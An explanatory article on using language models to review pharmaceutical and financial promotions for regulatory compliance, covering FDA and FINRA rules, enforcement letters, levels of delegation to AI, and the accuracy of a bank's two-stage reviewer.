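# Language models as compliance reviewers of promotions in regulated industries

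## What does a compliance reviewer of promotions do?

In promotional review, a company checks its marketing material against the law and its own rules before using it. Drug makers, medical device makers, brokers and banks do this because an advertisement in their industries can break the law without containing a false sentence. The reviewers have traditionally been physicians, lawyers, regulatory specialists and licensed supervisors. Companies now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for part of the reading, and some people in the industry want to accept a model's decision on routine material without a person checking it.

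The case for regulating these promotions is that the seller usually knows more than the buyer and has a commercial reason to emphasize a product's benefits. A patient cannot tell what a tablet does to the liver by looking at it, and an investor cannot judge a fund's risks from last year's return. *Presenting Risk Information in Prescription Drug and Medical Device Promotion* (2009), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains that risk information helps patients judge whether a drug may suit them, what to tell their doctor, and when to take precautions such as not driving. It cites an FDA survey, published in 2004, in which 60 percent of patients believed that drug advertisements contained too little information about risks. Doctors also need protection, because the research cited in the guidance found that advertising influences them, though they generally believe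 it does not.

### The legal tests

For prescription drugs in the United States, the basic offence is misbranding. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 352. Misbranded drugs and devices*, a drug is misbranded if its labelling is false or misleading "in any particular", and a misbranded drug is illegal to sell. Under the FDA's regulation on drug advertising, *21 CFR Part 202*, labelling extends beyond the bottle to brochures, mailings, films and the leaflets that sales representatives carry. Magazine and television advertisements fall under parallel rules, and an unlawful advertisement makes the company's own stocks of the drug misbranded.

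*Rx Drug Promotion and the Clear, Conspicuous, and Neutral Final Rule*, a 2024 talk by FDA lawyer Suzanna Boyle, reduces the rules for prescription drug promotion to a few requirements. A promotion must not be false or misleading about a drug's safety or effectiveness. It must reveal material facts, including the possible consequences of using the drug. It must also present risks in balance with benefits, a requirement known as fair balance. Under the advertising regulation, the risk information should be comparable "in depth and detail" with the claims for the drug, and about as prominent and readable. A misleading statement is still a violation even if a true statement appears on another page.

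The FDA also looks at the net impression, meaning what the whole promotion leads its audience to believe. In draft guidance from 2009, FDA staff illustrate this with an imaginary journal advertisement for an arthritis drug. Large bold headlines announce that the drug is safe, effective, convenient and widely prescribed, while a sentence in small plain type at the bottom of the page mentions a risk of serious infection. Every statement may be true, but readers may still think the drug is safer than it is. The staff judge such a page as a reasonable consumer would read it. If reasonable readers could interpret it in two ways and one is false, the company is responsible for the false one. The FDA has not finalized the guidance, so it describes the agency's thinking but is not binding.

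In US retail investment marketing, the rules come from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for broker-dealers, which are firms that buy and sell securities for customers. FINRA's Rule 2210 (*2210. Communications with the Public*) requires every communication to be "fair and balanced" and to give investors a sound basis for evaluating the facts. It bans false, exaggerated and promissory claims, as well as omissions of material facts that would make the communication misleading. It allows a firm to put information in a footnote only if investors will still understand the communication.

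The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, requires financial promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". A business without the regulator's authorisation generally needs an authorised firm to approve its promotions before use.

Each of these tests requires a reader to compare what a promotion conveys with what is true and relevant, rather than check it against a list of forbidden words. A company has to turn that comparison into a routine it can run hundreds of times a year.

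### A drug brochure, from draft to first use

Boyle's talk uses an invented drug, Arbitraer, a 100 mg tablet for seasonal allergy symptoms in adults. Suppose its maker wants a patient brochure, and that the approved label warns of drowsiness and tells patients not to drive until they know how the tablet affects them.

The brochure goes through medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review, the form that promotional review takes in drug and device companies. Companies set up MLR committees to protect themselves, and the details vary from firm to firm. A marketing team or its agency writes the draft and annotates each claim with its source. When a company sends FDA a draft for comment, FDA's *Providing Regulatory Submissions in Electronic and Non-Electronic Format* (2022) calls for annotations to give the page and lines of the prescribing information (the full approved label, written for doctors)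 or the page and paragraph of a journal article. The reviewers therefore work with the brochure, the label, the cited studies and the house rules, which typically include lessons from past reviews and from FDA letters to other companies.

The medical reviewer checks the science in a promotion. In pharmaphorum's *Accelerating the medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review leveraging AI*, Smita Kurne, a physician who consults for drug companies, says this means checking that claims agree with the label, that well-designed published trials support them, and that the brochure handles the trials' statistics and endpoints correctly. Safety information must appear alongside the claims of benefit so that doctor and patient can weigh the two.

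The regulatory reviewer compares the brochure with the current label and the FDA's rules. Many of the checks are small and specific, as FDA's *OPDP Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* illustrates. The company may call a drug "new" for about six months after it goes on the market. "Drug of choice" is a claim of superiority and needs evidence. The letters of the generic name must be at least half as large as those of the brand name, and the package insert must accompany the brochure. Other checks require judgment about wording. For example, a text that describes benefits in everyday English should warn patients of "fainting" rather than "syncope".

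The legal reviewer looks for legal risks outside FDA rules, such as a comparison that a competitor could sue over or a patient's photograph without a signed consent. Marketing revises the item in response to comments and resubmits it until all three functions sign off, usually in an electronic system that records who approved what and when. William McCully, co-founder of the AI company AITHENA, said the process takes an average of 15 days per item, according to a Reuters Events summary of a 2026 conference session. Websites and videos can take two or three months. McCully, whose company promotes a faster method, called much of this "dead time".

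When the company first uses the brochure, it sends a copy to the FDA with Form 2253 (a transmittal sheet) and the current label. According to instructions from the FDA (2021), the form records the drug and its application number, the label's date and identification number, the type of material, whether it addresses patients or professionals, and the date it first went out. A responsible official signs the form and, according to the instructions, will answer inquiries about the submission. The form has no field for the people who reviewed the brochure. The company may also send the annotated version that links claims to sources, which FDA guidance encourages but does not require.

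Form 2253 only notifies the FDA, which does not approve promotions in advance except in rare instances, for example as part of a compliance action. Makers of drugs with accelerated approval, a faster route to market on earlier evidence, must generally submit their materials at least 30 days before first using them once the launch period is over. Any company may also ask the FDA to comment on a draft, and the agency aims to reply within 45 days for the main launch materials. For most other brochures, MLR review is the only check before release. Reviewers also have to repeat it, because a brochure that passed may become misleading when the FDA adds a new warning to the label.

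### A fund advertisement

Suppose a broker-dealer wants to advertise a mutual fund on its website. Under FINRA Rule 2210, written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication, and a registered principal must approve most such material before use. A registered principal is a supervisor whose registration covers the product being advertised. For example, FINRA explains that the Series 26 registration for investment company products does not qualify a principal to approve an advertisement for a business development company, because such a company is not a registered investment company.

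The principal reads the advertisement against the fund's prospectus and performance record. An advertisement that quotes returns must show the standardised figures required by federal securities rules, along with the maximum sales charge. It may not imply that past performance will recur. Under FINRA rules, the firm then keeps a copy, the dates of first and last use, the source of any chart, the principal's name and the date of approval. The firm files the advertisement with FINRA's Advertising Regulation Department within 10 business days of first use, again naming the principal. If the advertisement ranks the fund by a measure that the fund company created, the firm must file it 10 business days before first use and wait for any changes from FINRA.

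FINRA staff read each filing and reply with a letter that states whether it meets the standards. In 2025, the letter on material already in use took 15 business days on average (FINRA, 2026). In the same notice, FINRA proposes to end the blanket requirement that a principal approve material before use. Someone outside the firm therefore also reviews a fund advertisement, though often after investors have seen it. FINRA knows from the start who approved the advertisement, which the FDA does not learn from Form 2253.

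### Three kinds of judgement

Much of the work in both industries is checking claims against their sources. Suppose the Arbitraer brochure promises relief within an hour for 70 percent of patients, but the cited trial found relief within three hours for 58 percent. The reviewer has both documents and can find the mismatch by opening the trial at the annotated page.

Annotations do not point a reviewer to facts that are missing. Suppose the brochure correctly describes the dose and the benefit but never mentions drowsiness. Every sentence in it would pass a source check. The reviewer has to remember the missing warning, from the label or from experience, and then decide whether it matters enough to require, since a short brochure cannot repeat the whole label. That decision depends partly on the rest of the page. Federal rules, which FindLaw reprints, treat labelling as misleading if it fails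 to reveal facts that are material in light of its other representations, including those its design suggests. For example, leaving out a warning about drowsiness is worse if the brochure shows a commuter driving.

To judge net impression, a reviewer reads the brochure as its audience will. Suppose a revised version includes the drowsiness warning, worded accurately but printed in pale grey type beneath a full-page picture of a smiling driver. This version would pass the source check and omits no facts, yet a patient may well conclude that driving is fine. The order of statements alone can also mislead. In an FDA example, a broadcast advertisement tells patients not to drink alcohol with a drug and then names drowsiness and nausea as common side effects. Listeners may infer that the side effects come only with drinking.

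Violations are either omissions or commissions. An omission leaves out something the audience needed, such as the drowsiness warning in the first brochure. A commission puts something false or misleading on the page, such as the inflated trial result or the smiling driver above the grey type.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

A reviewer can fail by passing bad material or by stopping good material, so a fair score needs two numbers. The detection rate is the share of violating items that a reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of compliant items that a reviewer flags. Here is an invented reviewer's record on 100 brochures, 20 of which break a rule:

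| Brochures | Number | Flagged | Passed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a commission | 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% detection |
| With an omission | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% detection |
| Compliant | 80 | 8 | 72 | 10% false alarms |
| All | 100 | 21 | 79 | |

The overall detection rate is 13 out of 20, or 65 percent, but this reviewer is much weaker on omissions. Neither the detection rate nor the false alarm rate means much alone, because a reviewer could detect every violation by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing.

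The share of flags that are right also depends on how much of the material breaks a rule, even if the reviewer performs the same. In the table, 13 of the 21 flags are right. If only 4 brochures in 100 broke a rule and the overall rates stayed the same, about one flag in five would be right, and the people who deal with the flags would spend most of their time on false alarms. Published tests often use "sensitivity" for the detection rate and "precision" for the share of flags that are right.

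### Automated reviewers and automated approvers

An automated reviewer is a language model system that reads a promotion and reports whether it breaks a rule. It might flag a sentence that its source does not support, or a missing drowsiness warning. A person then reads the promotion and decides whether to release it. An automated approver is an automated reviewer used without this human step, so the company releases any promotion it passes. The same model can serve in either role, depending on what the company does with a pass.

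In a pharmaphorum article, Kurne proposes both arrangements, with a model sorting local versions of brochures that the company has already approved globally. If the local team has changed or added content, the model highlights the changes and a person still reviews them, but more briefly. If the team has only localised the text and the model finds no errors, the brochure can go straight to approval without manual review. Kurne still maintains that AI cannot replace a reviewer's professional thinking.

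The reviewer in the table passed 79 brochures, of which 7 were unlawful, and 6 of those 7 had something missing. If the reviewer were a model, a person reading after it could catch the 7, but all of them would go out if the model had final approval.

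## What does the enforcement record show that human reviewers miss?

Human reviewers regularly approve promotions that regulators later fault. A company deciding whether to trust an automated reviewer should compare it with human reviewers' record rather than with a perfect reviewer. FINRA's statistics give a failure rate, because its staff review everything that firms file. The FDA's published letters about individual promotions show what kinds of mistakes reviewers miss, but not how often they miss them.

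### Approved material that fails FINRA's review

Between January 2023 and December 2025, firms filed 172,898 retail communications with FINRA after first using them, as its rules required. FINRA staff found 10 percent of them, roughly 17,000, noncompliant. A registered principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, so a qualified person should already have read and passed each one.

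Firms filed another 4,501 items before first use, and staff found 24 percent of them noncompliant. New members account for most of the difference. In its first year of membership, a firm must file widely distributed retail communications at least 10 days before using them. New members filed 1,295 such items, and 889 of them (69 percent) were noncompliant, about four-fifths of all the noncompliant items filed before use. Only about 6 percent of the other items were noncompliant, a lower rate than for material already in use.

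A principal, who is a licensed supervisor, also had to approve the new firms' material. The firms' high failure rate may come from worse drafts as well as weaker review, but either way the principal's approval did not ensure that the material complied.

FINRA counts a filing as noncompliant if it has any violation, from a technical defect to a false promise of returns. Its staff commonly raise misleading language, inadequate risk disclosure and the presentation of performance. The published figures do not separate these problems, so they cannot show how many of the 17,000 items left something out. The figures also cover a narrow range of material. Investment company communications, such as fund advertisements, made up 150,295 of the items filed after use. The average firm filed 299 items over the three years but the median firm filed eight, so a few large firms dominate the total.

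The 10 percent is the share of approved material that breaks a rule, not the share of violations that principals miss. Suppose one principal receives 100 drafts, 10 of which break a rule, and approves them all. This principal catches none of the violations, and 10 percent of the approved drafts break a rule. Another principal receives 100 drafts, 55 of which break a rule, and stops 50 of those. This principal catches 91 percent of the violations, but 5 of the 50 approved drafts, again 10 percent, break a rule. FINRA sees only what firms file, so its figures would be the same for both principals.

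A firm would need to know what its principals had stopped to compare their detection rate with a model's. The 10 percent figure is still a useful benchmark for what a firm releases. If FINRA staff faulted more than one in ten of the fund advertisements a model had passed, the model would be doing worse than the present system on that material.

### The FDA's campaign

On 9 September 2025 the FDA announced it was sending thousands of letters warning drug companies to remove misleading advertisements. It also issued about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters to companies whose advertisements it considered deceptive. The law firm Manatt's summary, *FDA Releases Enforcement Letters Related to DTC Advertising*, describes the cease-and-desist letters as a mix of warning letters and untitled letters. Untitled letters allege less serious violations than warning letters do.

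In its announcement, the FDA said that it had once sent more than a hundred warning letters a year, but that it sent drug companies one in 2023 and none in 2024. Some enforcement continued through untitled letters, and the agency's public list, FDA's *Untitled Letters*, has four for 2023 and five for 2024.

*Prescription Drugs and Biologics 2025 FDA Advertising & Promotion Enforcement Letters*, a chart by the law firm King & Spalding, lists 64 untitled letters and 10 warning letters about approved drugs and biologics. Of these 74 letters, 61 are dated 9 September. The chart leaves out the letters that the FDA sent in the same campaign to telehealth companies and pharmacies that sell compounded drugs, which are versions a pharmacy mixes itself.

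The pace slowed in 2026 but stayed well above that of 2023 and 2024. The FDA's Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) posted nine untitled letters and one warning letter in the first quarter, according to Covington & Burling's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026), and ten untitled letters in the second. The count of untitled letters reached 21 in July, according to Levy and Koblitz's *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (2026). The FDA sent another to Arcutis Biotherapeutics in December, bringing the year's total to at least 22.

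### What the FDA objected to

King & Spalding list the alleged violations in each letter from 2025. Covington & Burling summarise the ten untitled letters from the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how many letters made each allegation, and many made more than one.

| Allegation | 2025 (74 letters) | Second quarter of 2026 (10 letters) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated or unsupported benefit | 46 (62%) | 6 |
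| Risk played down | 36 (49%) | 6 |
| Risk or other material information left out | 26 (35%) | 5 |

The chart has no category for net impression, but that was the main issue in most of the letters about played-down risk. Of those 36 letters, 30 concerned television commercials. A prescription drug commercial must include a "major statement" of the drug's main risks. The FDA usually objected that fast scene changes, striking images or music kept viewers from taking in the statement, and seldom that the statement was missing.

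In a commercial for the cholesterol drug Nexlizet, cartoon "lipid lurkers" swam through an artery, did flips and talked to each other during the major statement. A reviewer who read only the script could not have seen the problem.

The FDA raised the same issue with written material in its 2026 letters. In seven of the ten, it acknowledged that a caveat or the correct information appeared somewhere in the promotion, but said that this did not undo the misleading impression. One letter concerned a website for Niktimvo, a treatment for chronic graft-versus-host disease, in which transplanted donor cells attack the patient's body. The website reported that 75 percent of people (59 of 79) had a response. That figure was correct and would have passed a source check, but all 59 responses were partial, and the FDA said the claim implied complete ones. The page defined both terms, but the FDA considered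 this insufficient.

A caveat in a promotion suggests that someone at the company had noticed a weakness in the claim. A webpage for the migraine drug Vyepti said that 40 percent of patients on the higher dose were "100% migraine free" for a month or more. A footnote called this a "post hoc analysis", meaning the researchers had not planned it before the trial. The FDA said that the result might be due to chance and that the footnote did not correct the message.

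Some of what the record shows as reviewers' mistakes may be decisions in which a company sees a risk and judges that a disclaimer will cover it. Covington & Burling report that Taiho Oncology, which makes the bile duct cancer drug Lytgobi, published survival results from a trial with no comparison group. Without one, nobody can tell whether the drug or the natural course of the disease produced the results. Taiho's website warned that the results might not be interpretable, and the FDA had raised similar concerns with the company in 2022, three years before the untitled letter. Taiho therefore knew about the objection when it published the results.

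Of the 26 letters from 2025 that alleged an omission, 15 said that all or part of the material gave no risk information. None of those 15 concerned a television commercial. Five were about interviews or other promotional videos, four about exhibition booth panels, three about sponsored links, and one each about a chief executive's Instagram post, a corporate website and a set of video-call backgrounds. Only seven of the 42 letters about television commercials alleged an omission, and in each case the commercial left out only part of the required information.

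A likely reason is that everyone who works on a television commercial knows that it is an advertisement and needs a risk statement. An interview or a booth panel may not look like an advertisement, and it may reach reviewers late or never. In 9 of the 26 omission letters, the FDA also alleged that the company had failed to submit the material on Form 2253. A company that did not file an item as a promotion may not have sent it to MLR review either. A better reviewer, human or automated, would not catch a violation in material that nobody submits.

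### Four promotions that drew letters

**The TOBI Podhaler video.** On 13 July 2026, the FDA objected to a promotional video for Viatris's TOBI Podhaler, an inhaler that delivers an antibiotic powder to people with cystic fibrosis. According to Fierce Pharma's *Viatris runs into FDA roadblock after advertising on-the-go use*, a patient in the video loves being able to use the inhaler in the car on the way to school. The patient's parent adds that they can use it "anywhere", including while running out of the door.

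The approved instructions have 23 steps and call for adequate lighting and stable conditions, according to *(My FDA, Just Wrote Me) A Letter*, an analysis by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory. A patient who does not empty the capsules completely, or lets them get damp, may receive too little of the drug. The video included some information about how to use the inhaler, but the FDA said this did not correct the impression that patients could take the drug anywhere without concern.

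The reviewers misjudged the net impression. The family may have described their own experience truthfully, so checking that the quotations were genuine would not have revealed the problem. A reviewer had to ask what other patients would conclude from the story and compare that with the instructions. The FDA had made similar objections earlier in the year. Sheppard Mullin's *What to Watch* (2026) names oversimplified instructions as one of two issues in a batch of letters about television advertisements.

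Viatris had submitted the video to the FDA on Form 2253, which makes internal review likely but does not prove it.

On 15 July 2026, the FDA sent an untitled letter about Sanofi's emails to health professionals promoting Beyfortus, an antibody that protects infants against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections. The FDA had approved Beyfortus to prevent RSV disease of the lower respiratory tract, but the emails urged readers to "help prevent RSV disease in infants". The FDA read this as a claim that Beyfortus prevents RSV disease in general, including infections of the nose and throat.

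Sanofi included the full approved use in the email, under the heading "Indication". In its letter, the FDA acknowledged both this text and a sentence in the email that abbreviated lower respiratory tract infection, but found that the wording further down could not correct the impression created by the main claims.

Either a source check or a judgement of the email's net impression could have caught the problem. Checking the headline against the label would have shown that the words "lower respiratory tract" were missing. A reviewer who then found the full indication further down might have considered the matter settled, unless they also judged the overall impression the email gave. A presence check, meaning a closed question about whether one named fact appears in the material, would have passed the email because the indication was there.

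Sanofi also filed its emails on Form 2253, so they too had probably gone through internal review. The company had reason to be careful, since it had received an untitled letter about its diabetes drug Tzield in September 2025.

Levy and Koblitz doubt that either promotion did any harm. They argue that nobody is likely to prescribe or administer a drug because of such an email or video alone, and that the agency is reading claims "very literally and narrowly". If they are right, the reviewers at Sanofi and Viatris judged their audience reasonably and the regulator has become stricter. An outsider cannot tell from the letters whether that is what happened or the reviewers missed something.

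BeOne Medicines made two branded video-call backgrounds for Microsoft Teams to promote its cancer drug Tevimbra. They carried the slogan "Bringing more to the table in upper GI cancers" beside a picture of a long dinner table, curved like the upper digestive tract. A second line said the drug was approved in "certain" upper gastrointestinal cancers. In a letter of 17 December 2025, the FDA objected that the backgrounds left out all risk information and the full indication. Tevimbra's label limits it to particular cancers at particular stages and, for some uses, requires chemotherapy alongside it.

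This omission is easy to see once someone looks for the risk information. The word "certain" suggests that someone had considered the limits on the drug's use, but viewers cannot tell from it what those limits are. Covington & Burling's summary does not mention internal review. King & Spalding's chart records no allegation that BeOne failed to file Form 2253, which is weak evidence that the backgrounds went through the company's normal process.

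In December 2026, RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported on a *Good Morning America* interview with the gymnast Simone Biles, a spokesperson for Arcutis (*FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment*). Biles discussed using the company's drug Zoryve and its benefits but did not mention its risks.

The failure was again an omission, but it may have happened after any review was over. Before an interview, a company can review the briefing notes and train the spokesperson, but it cannot approve the answers as it would the final text of a brochure. It is not publicly known whether Arcutis reviewed any preparation for the segment.

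The FDA had warned drug companies about interviews in September 2025, when it sent letters about those promoting the weight-loss drugs Zepbound and Wegovy and the acid reflux drug Voquezna. A company that has been warned may still repeat the problem. Sprout Pharmaceuticals received a warning letter about its drug Addyi in 2020 and another in 2025 for an Instagram post by its chief executive that the FDA described as similarly misleading.

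### The limits of enforcement data

The number of letters depends heavily on how much enforcement the FDA chooses to do. Its drug centre sent 5 untitled letters in 2024 and 63 in 2025, an increase too large for worse advertising alone to explain. Most of the 2025 letters followed a presidential memorandum on consumer advertising, issued on the same day as the FDA's announcement. The many letters about television commercials therefore reflect the campaign's target and do not show that reviewers handle commercials worse than brochures.

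The FDA may also have changed its threshold for sending a letter. Arnall Golden Gregory point out that the TOBI and Beyfortus letters each allege a single violation, whereas companies used to believe that the agency pursued only material with several violations. Levy and Koblitz suspect the FDA is sending some letters to meet an internal quota, but offer no direct evidence of one. Regulators' growing use of AI to scan advertisements may again change what they find.

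Untitled letters also record the FDA's allegations, which no court has tested. Cope, Griffin and Cho (2026) argue in *FDA's Crackdown On Drug Ads Conflicts With Precedent* that the agency has departed from its past positions. The public record is one-sided. The FDA's list of untitled letters has a column for companies' responses, but it contains only one for 2017 to November 2025. Many entries have a close-out letter, which ends the matter without showing whether the company agreed.

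The letters are an imperfect answer key for testing a model. Some experienced lawyers disagree with the FDA about the Beyfortus emails, so a model that approves them may not be wrong. The complete omissions make a more reliable test, because it is hard to defend a promotion that describes a drug's benefits and none of its risks.

FINRA's filings come closer to a systematic record, because staff review each one whether or not anyone has complained. They are still not a random sample of broker-dealer marketing, because they cover only communications that firms had to file. For established firms, that means material about specified products. New firms must file more broadly, but only 153 of the 339 that joined between 2023 and 2025 filed anything under the first-year rule. The statistics do not show whether the other 186 had nothing to file or failed to file required material.

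In the United Kingdom, the Financial Conduct Authority counts the promotions that firms change or withdraw after it intervenes. That count can rise because promotions have become worse or because the regulator is checking more of them, so it has the same weakness as a count of FDA letters.

These records omit violations that nobody detected, which may last for years. Levy and Koblitz note that the TOBI video's reference code, TOBI-2022-0131, suggests that Viatris had used the video since 2022. If so, the FDA did not object to it for about four years, even though the agency requires companies to submit such material at first use.

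Research on social media also suggests that missing risk information is far more common than 26 letters in a year would imply. In a September 2025 announcement, the FDA cited a 2024 review which found that every pharmaceutical post studied mentioned benefits but only 33 percent mentioned potential harms. That figure is not an error rate for promotional review, because companies do not write or review everything that people post about their drugs.

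Regulators also do not record the lawful promotions that reviewers wrongly stopped or weakened. Enforcement data therefore cannot show how often human reviewers raise false alarms, and a committee that blocks a lot of acceptable material can look excellent in those data. A company could estimate both how often its reviewers miss violations and how often they object to lawful material only by testing them on promotions whose status it already knew.

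## How do language models review promotions, and how accurate are they?

A company can use a language model for anything from checking a first draft for errors to making the final decision on an advertisement. The model's accuracy matters more as the company delegates more of the decision to it.

### Four degrees of delegation

The most cautious way to use a model is to have it check a draft before people review it. The team producing the Arbitraer brochure would run it through a model, correct what the model flagged and send the result to medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review as usual. If the model overlooked the missing drowsiness warning, each of the reviewers could still notice it.

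Veeva, which makes the PromoMats software that drug companies use to manage MLR review, sells a tool of this kind. Its Quick Check Agent looks for editorial, brand, market, channel and compliance issues "before content reaches MLR" (Veeva, 2025). Such a check would suit much of what people now correct by hand. Veeva's *AI in MLR* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at ten drug companies. Of the 65 who answered a question about the problems they commonly spend time correcting, 82 percent chose unsupported claims or missing references, and 42 percent chose spelling, grammar or punctuation.

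A company can also use a model to sort items by risk. People then concentrate on the items it ranks as risky and give the rest a quick look or none, so a violation in the low-risk group may reach the public unread. Möller (2026) sorted 56,198 web pages this way in *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites*. Fixed rules and a cheaper model screened every page and sent 18,215 to a deeper review. The other 37,983, about two-thirds, stayed in the low-priority group. A model then re-examined 300 low-priority pages, chosen because they looked riskier than the rest, and flagged 100 of them. No human specialist judged those pages, so the result does not show how many had real problems.

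If nobody reads the promotions that a model sorts as low-risk, the sorting amounts to approval. Kurne proposes letting local versions of an approved brochure skip manual review when the model finds no errors, so the model's check would serve as approval for that type of material.

A model used as a second reader reviews the same item as the human reviewers, who see its findings and make the decision. Veeva's Content Agent, released in December 2025, is close to this. It answers questions about a document, summarises it and analyses its images. Veeva (2026) announced in June that it had bought Copli and was selling Copli's product as Falcon MLR, which checks promotions against approved labels and local regulations. Veeva says Falcon could eliminate 70 percent or more of manual MLR labour within five years, but does not say whether people would read each item faster or stop reading some items.

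In *From automation to oversight*, Holah (2026) wants AI to check claims and references, and people to interpret the results and make the final decision. Holah manages the review business of IQVIA, a healthcare data and services company. Holah also says that drug companies' reference libraries often contain duplicate and outdated documents, which AI systems handle less well than experienced staff do.

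At the highest degree of delegation, the model is an automated approver that approves promotions alone. Neither Veeva nor IQVIA says that any company uses its tools this way. The Capital One researchers whose system is described below want people to supervise it and do not say that the bank uses it.

Some rules also prevent firms from relying on a model alone to approve promotions, however accurate it is. According to Holah, the body that administers the UK drug industry's code of practice says that AI alone cannot fulfil the requirement for a nominated signatory to certify material. For US broker-dealers, FINRA's Rule 2210 still requires a registered principal to approve most retail communications.

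Advertising platforms come closest to approval by machine. By the end of 2025, Google was reviewing most new responsive search ads, its standard text format, at the moment of submission, according to the trade site PPC Land. Google says it stops more than 99 percent of violating ads before anyone sees them, according to heise online's *Google blocked over 8 billion ads with AI assistance in 2025*. Google can count only the violations it eventually identifies, so the true share may be lower. It is also enforcing its own policies, so a drug company whose ad passes still has to meet the FDA's requirements.

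### Regulators' scanning of advertisements

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an independent regulator that covers advertising in all media, has published more about its use of AI than the FDA has. The ASA collects advertisements from social media, search results and display space after they are published. Machine learning models, increasingly including language models, flag those likely to break a rule. Each week staff receive a list of the flagged advertisements with an explanation of the possible problem, and experts decide what to do about them.

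The ASA's AI system scanned 28 million advertisements in 2024, ten times as many as in 2023, and nearly 60 million in 2025. According to the *ASA & CAP Annual Report 2025*, the scans informed 36 regulatory projects. Advertisers changed or removed 22,383 advertisements that year as a result of all the ASA's work, including its handling of public complaints. The Media Leader's *ASA's AI monitoring system processed twice as many ads last year* credits all of these changes to the AI system, which overstates its effect. The article also links the system to 68 formal rulings, 23 percent of those the ASA published in 2025, which is a better measure of the scanning's contribution.

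In its September 2025 announcement, the FDA said it was already using AI to "proactively surveil and review drug ads", but gave no figures for how many ads it had scanned or how accurate the tools were. Jason Cober, a former lead project manager in the FDA's promotion office, told a conference in March 2026 that "we don't know how they are using Elsa", the agency's internal AI tool (Eglovitch, 2026, *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion*).

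Later that spring, FDA officials acknowledged using AI in connection with untitled letters and warning letters about promotions, according to Turow's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, a 2026 note for the law firm Skadden. The agency had previously said in public that it did not use AI for enforcement communications. Turow does not report whether the AI finds the advertisements, analyses them or helps to draft the letters.

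Steven Musser, an FDA official, said that an AI tool may report that 100 papers reach one conclusion and three reach another without accounting for which studies were better designed. This limitation matters for drug claims because several of the FDA's objections to recent promotions, such as those to Taiho's survival results, depended on judging how well a trial was designed.

### The Capital One system

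In *A Multi-Stage Workflow for the Review of Marketing Content*, Capital One researchers Purpura, Chen and Shinde (2026) explain how a bank might build an automated reviewer and how well one version worked. They started with 680 marketing emails and 460 compliance requirements, which their team had summarised to an average of 176 words each. One sample draft offers a checking account with no monthly fee for the first six months. Under the matching requirement, an advertisement with a temporary waiver must give the date when the fee begins.

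Checking one draft against every requirement would take 460 judgements, so the system first shortens the list. An embedding model converts the draft and each requirement into lists of numbers, which are similar when the texts have related meanings. The system then ranks the requirements by their similarity to the draft and keeps the top 50, which reduces the number of judgements by 89 percent.

The researchers chose a list of 50 requirements because it was the shortest that contained at least 80 percent of the relevant requirements for 80 percent of the drafts. After they trained the embedding model on their own data, the list contained an average of 89 percent of the relevant requirements (a recall of 0.89), and the system never checks the rest. The true recall may be lower, because the researchers had labelled only the 100 requirements that an earlier version of the embedding model ranked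 closest to each draft. Relevant requirements outside those 100 were not counted as missed.

In the second stage, a language model checks the draft against the 50 requirements one at a time. For each requirement, it writes out its reasoning, then answers "True" if it finds a violation or "False" if it does not. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) two small models for this task. Both are from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, with about 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

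The test material was synthetic. A language model rewrote a compliant draft to break one requirement, changing as little else as possible, and explained the violation. A separate call to the model confirmed that the draft now broke the requirement. The model then removed the violation to produce a compliant version in the same style. The final test set paired drafts with requirements, with 2,162 violating pairs and 2,162 compliant ones.

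This method produces thousands of labelled examples cheaply, but the labels reflect a model's judgement rather than a lawyer's. The violations are also probably clearer than many that reach regulators, because a model must be able to insert and then confirm them. A case like the Niktimvo website, where an accurate response rate carried a misleading implication, would be hard to produce this way.

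The best 3-billion-parameter model detected 74 percent of the violations, and 64 percent of its flags were right. Given 100 violating pairs and 100 compliant pairs, it would therefore catch 74 violations and raise about 115 flags in all. The other 41 flags would fall on compliant pairs, a false-alarm rate of about 41 percent. The last column of this table is calculated the same way.

| Model size and what training rewarded | Detection rate | Share of flags that are right | Implied false-alarm rate |
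|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion: readable format, matching explanation | 92% | 50% | 92% |
| 3 billion: readable format, correct answer | 43% | 56% | 34% |
| 3 billion: readable format, correct answer, matching explanation | 74% | 59% | 52% |
| 3 billion: readable format, matching explanation | 74% | 64% | 41% |

The smaller model has the highest detection rate, but it flags compliant drafts as often as violating ones, so its flags don't help distinguish the two.

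In the kind of training used for the last two rows, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns to favor those that earn a higher reward. Surprisingly, adding a reward for correct answers made the larger model slightly worse than rewarding only the format and the similarity of its explanation to a reference explanation. Purpura and colleagues suspect that the model learns more from an explanation than from a bare "True" or "False".

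The researchers also counted answers that their software could not read as "no violation". About 5.5 percent of the best model's answers did not follow the required format, so these may have counted as passes by default. A bank that followed the same rule would clear a draft when the model's answer could not be read, but it should treat such an answer as a failure.

### From test scores to a review queue

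The two stages can miss different violations. If their errors are independent, the system catches 0.89 × 0.74, or about 66 percent, of all violations. If the errors are not independent, the same two rates still put the figure between 63 and 74 percent. A larger uncertainty is that the researchers measured the first stage on all relevant requirements, and the requirements that drafts break may be easier or harder to retrieve.

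False alarms depend much more on the material. Half the pairs in the test broke a requirement, but a company's real drafts should do much better. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 pairs are violations and the best model has the same detection and false-alarm rates as in the test:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating pairs | 74 | 26 | 100 |
| Compliant pairs | 369 | 531 | 900 |
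| All pairs | 443 | 557 | 1,000 |

The model flagged 44 percent of the pairs, and 74 of its 443 flags, or one in six, were right. In the balanced test, almost two in three flags were right.

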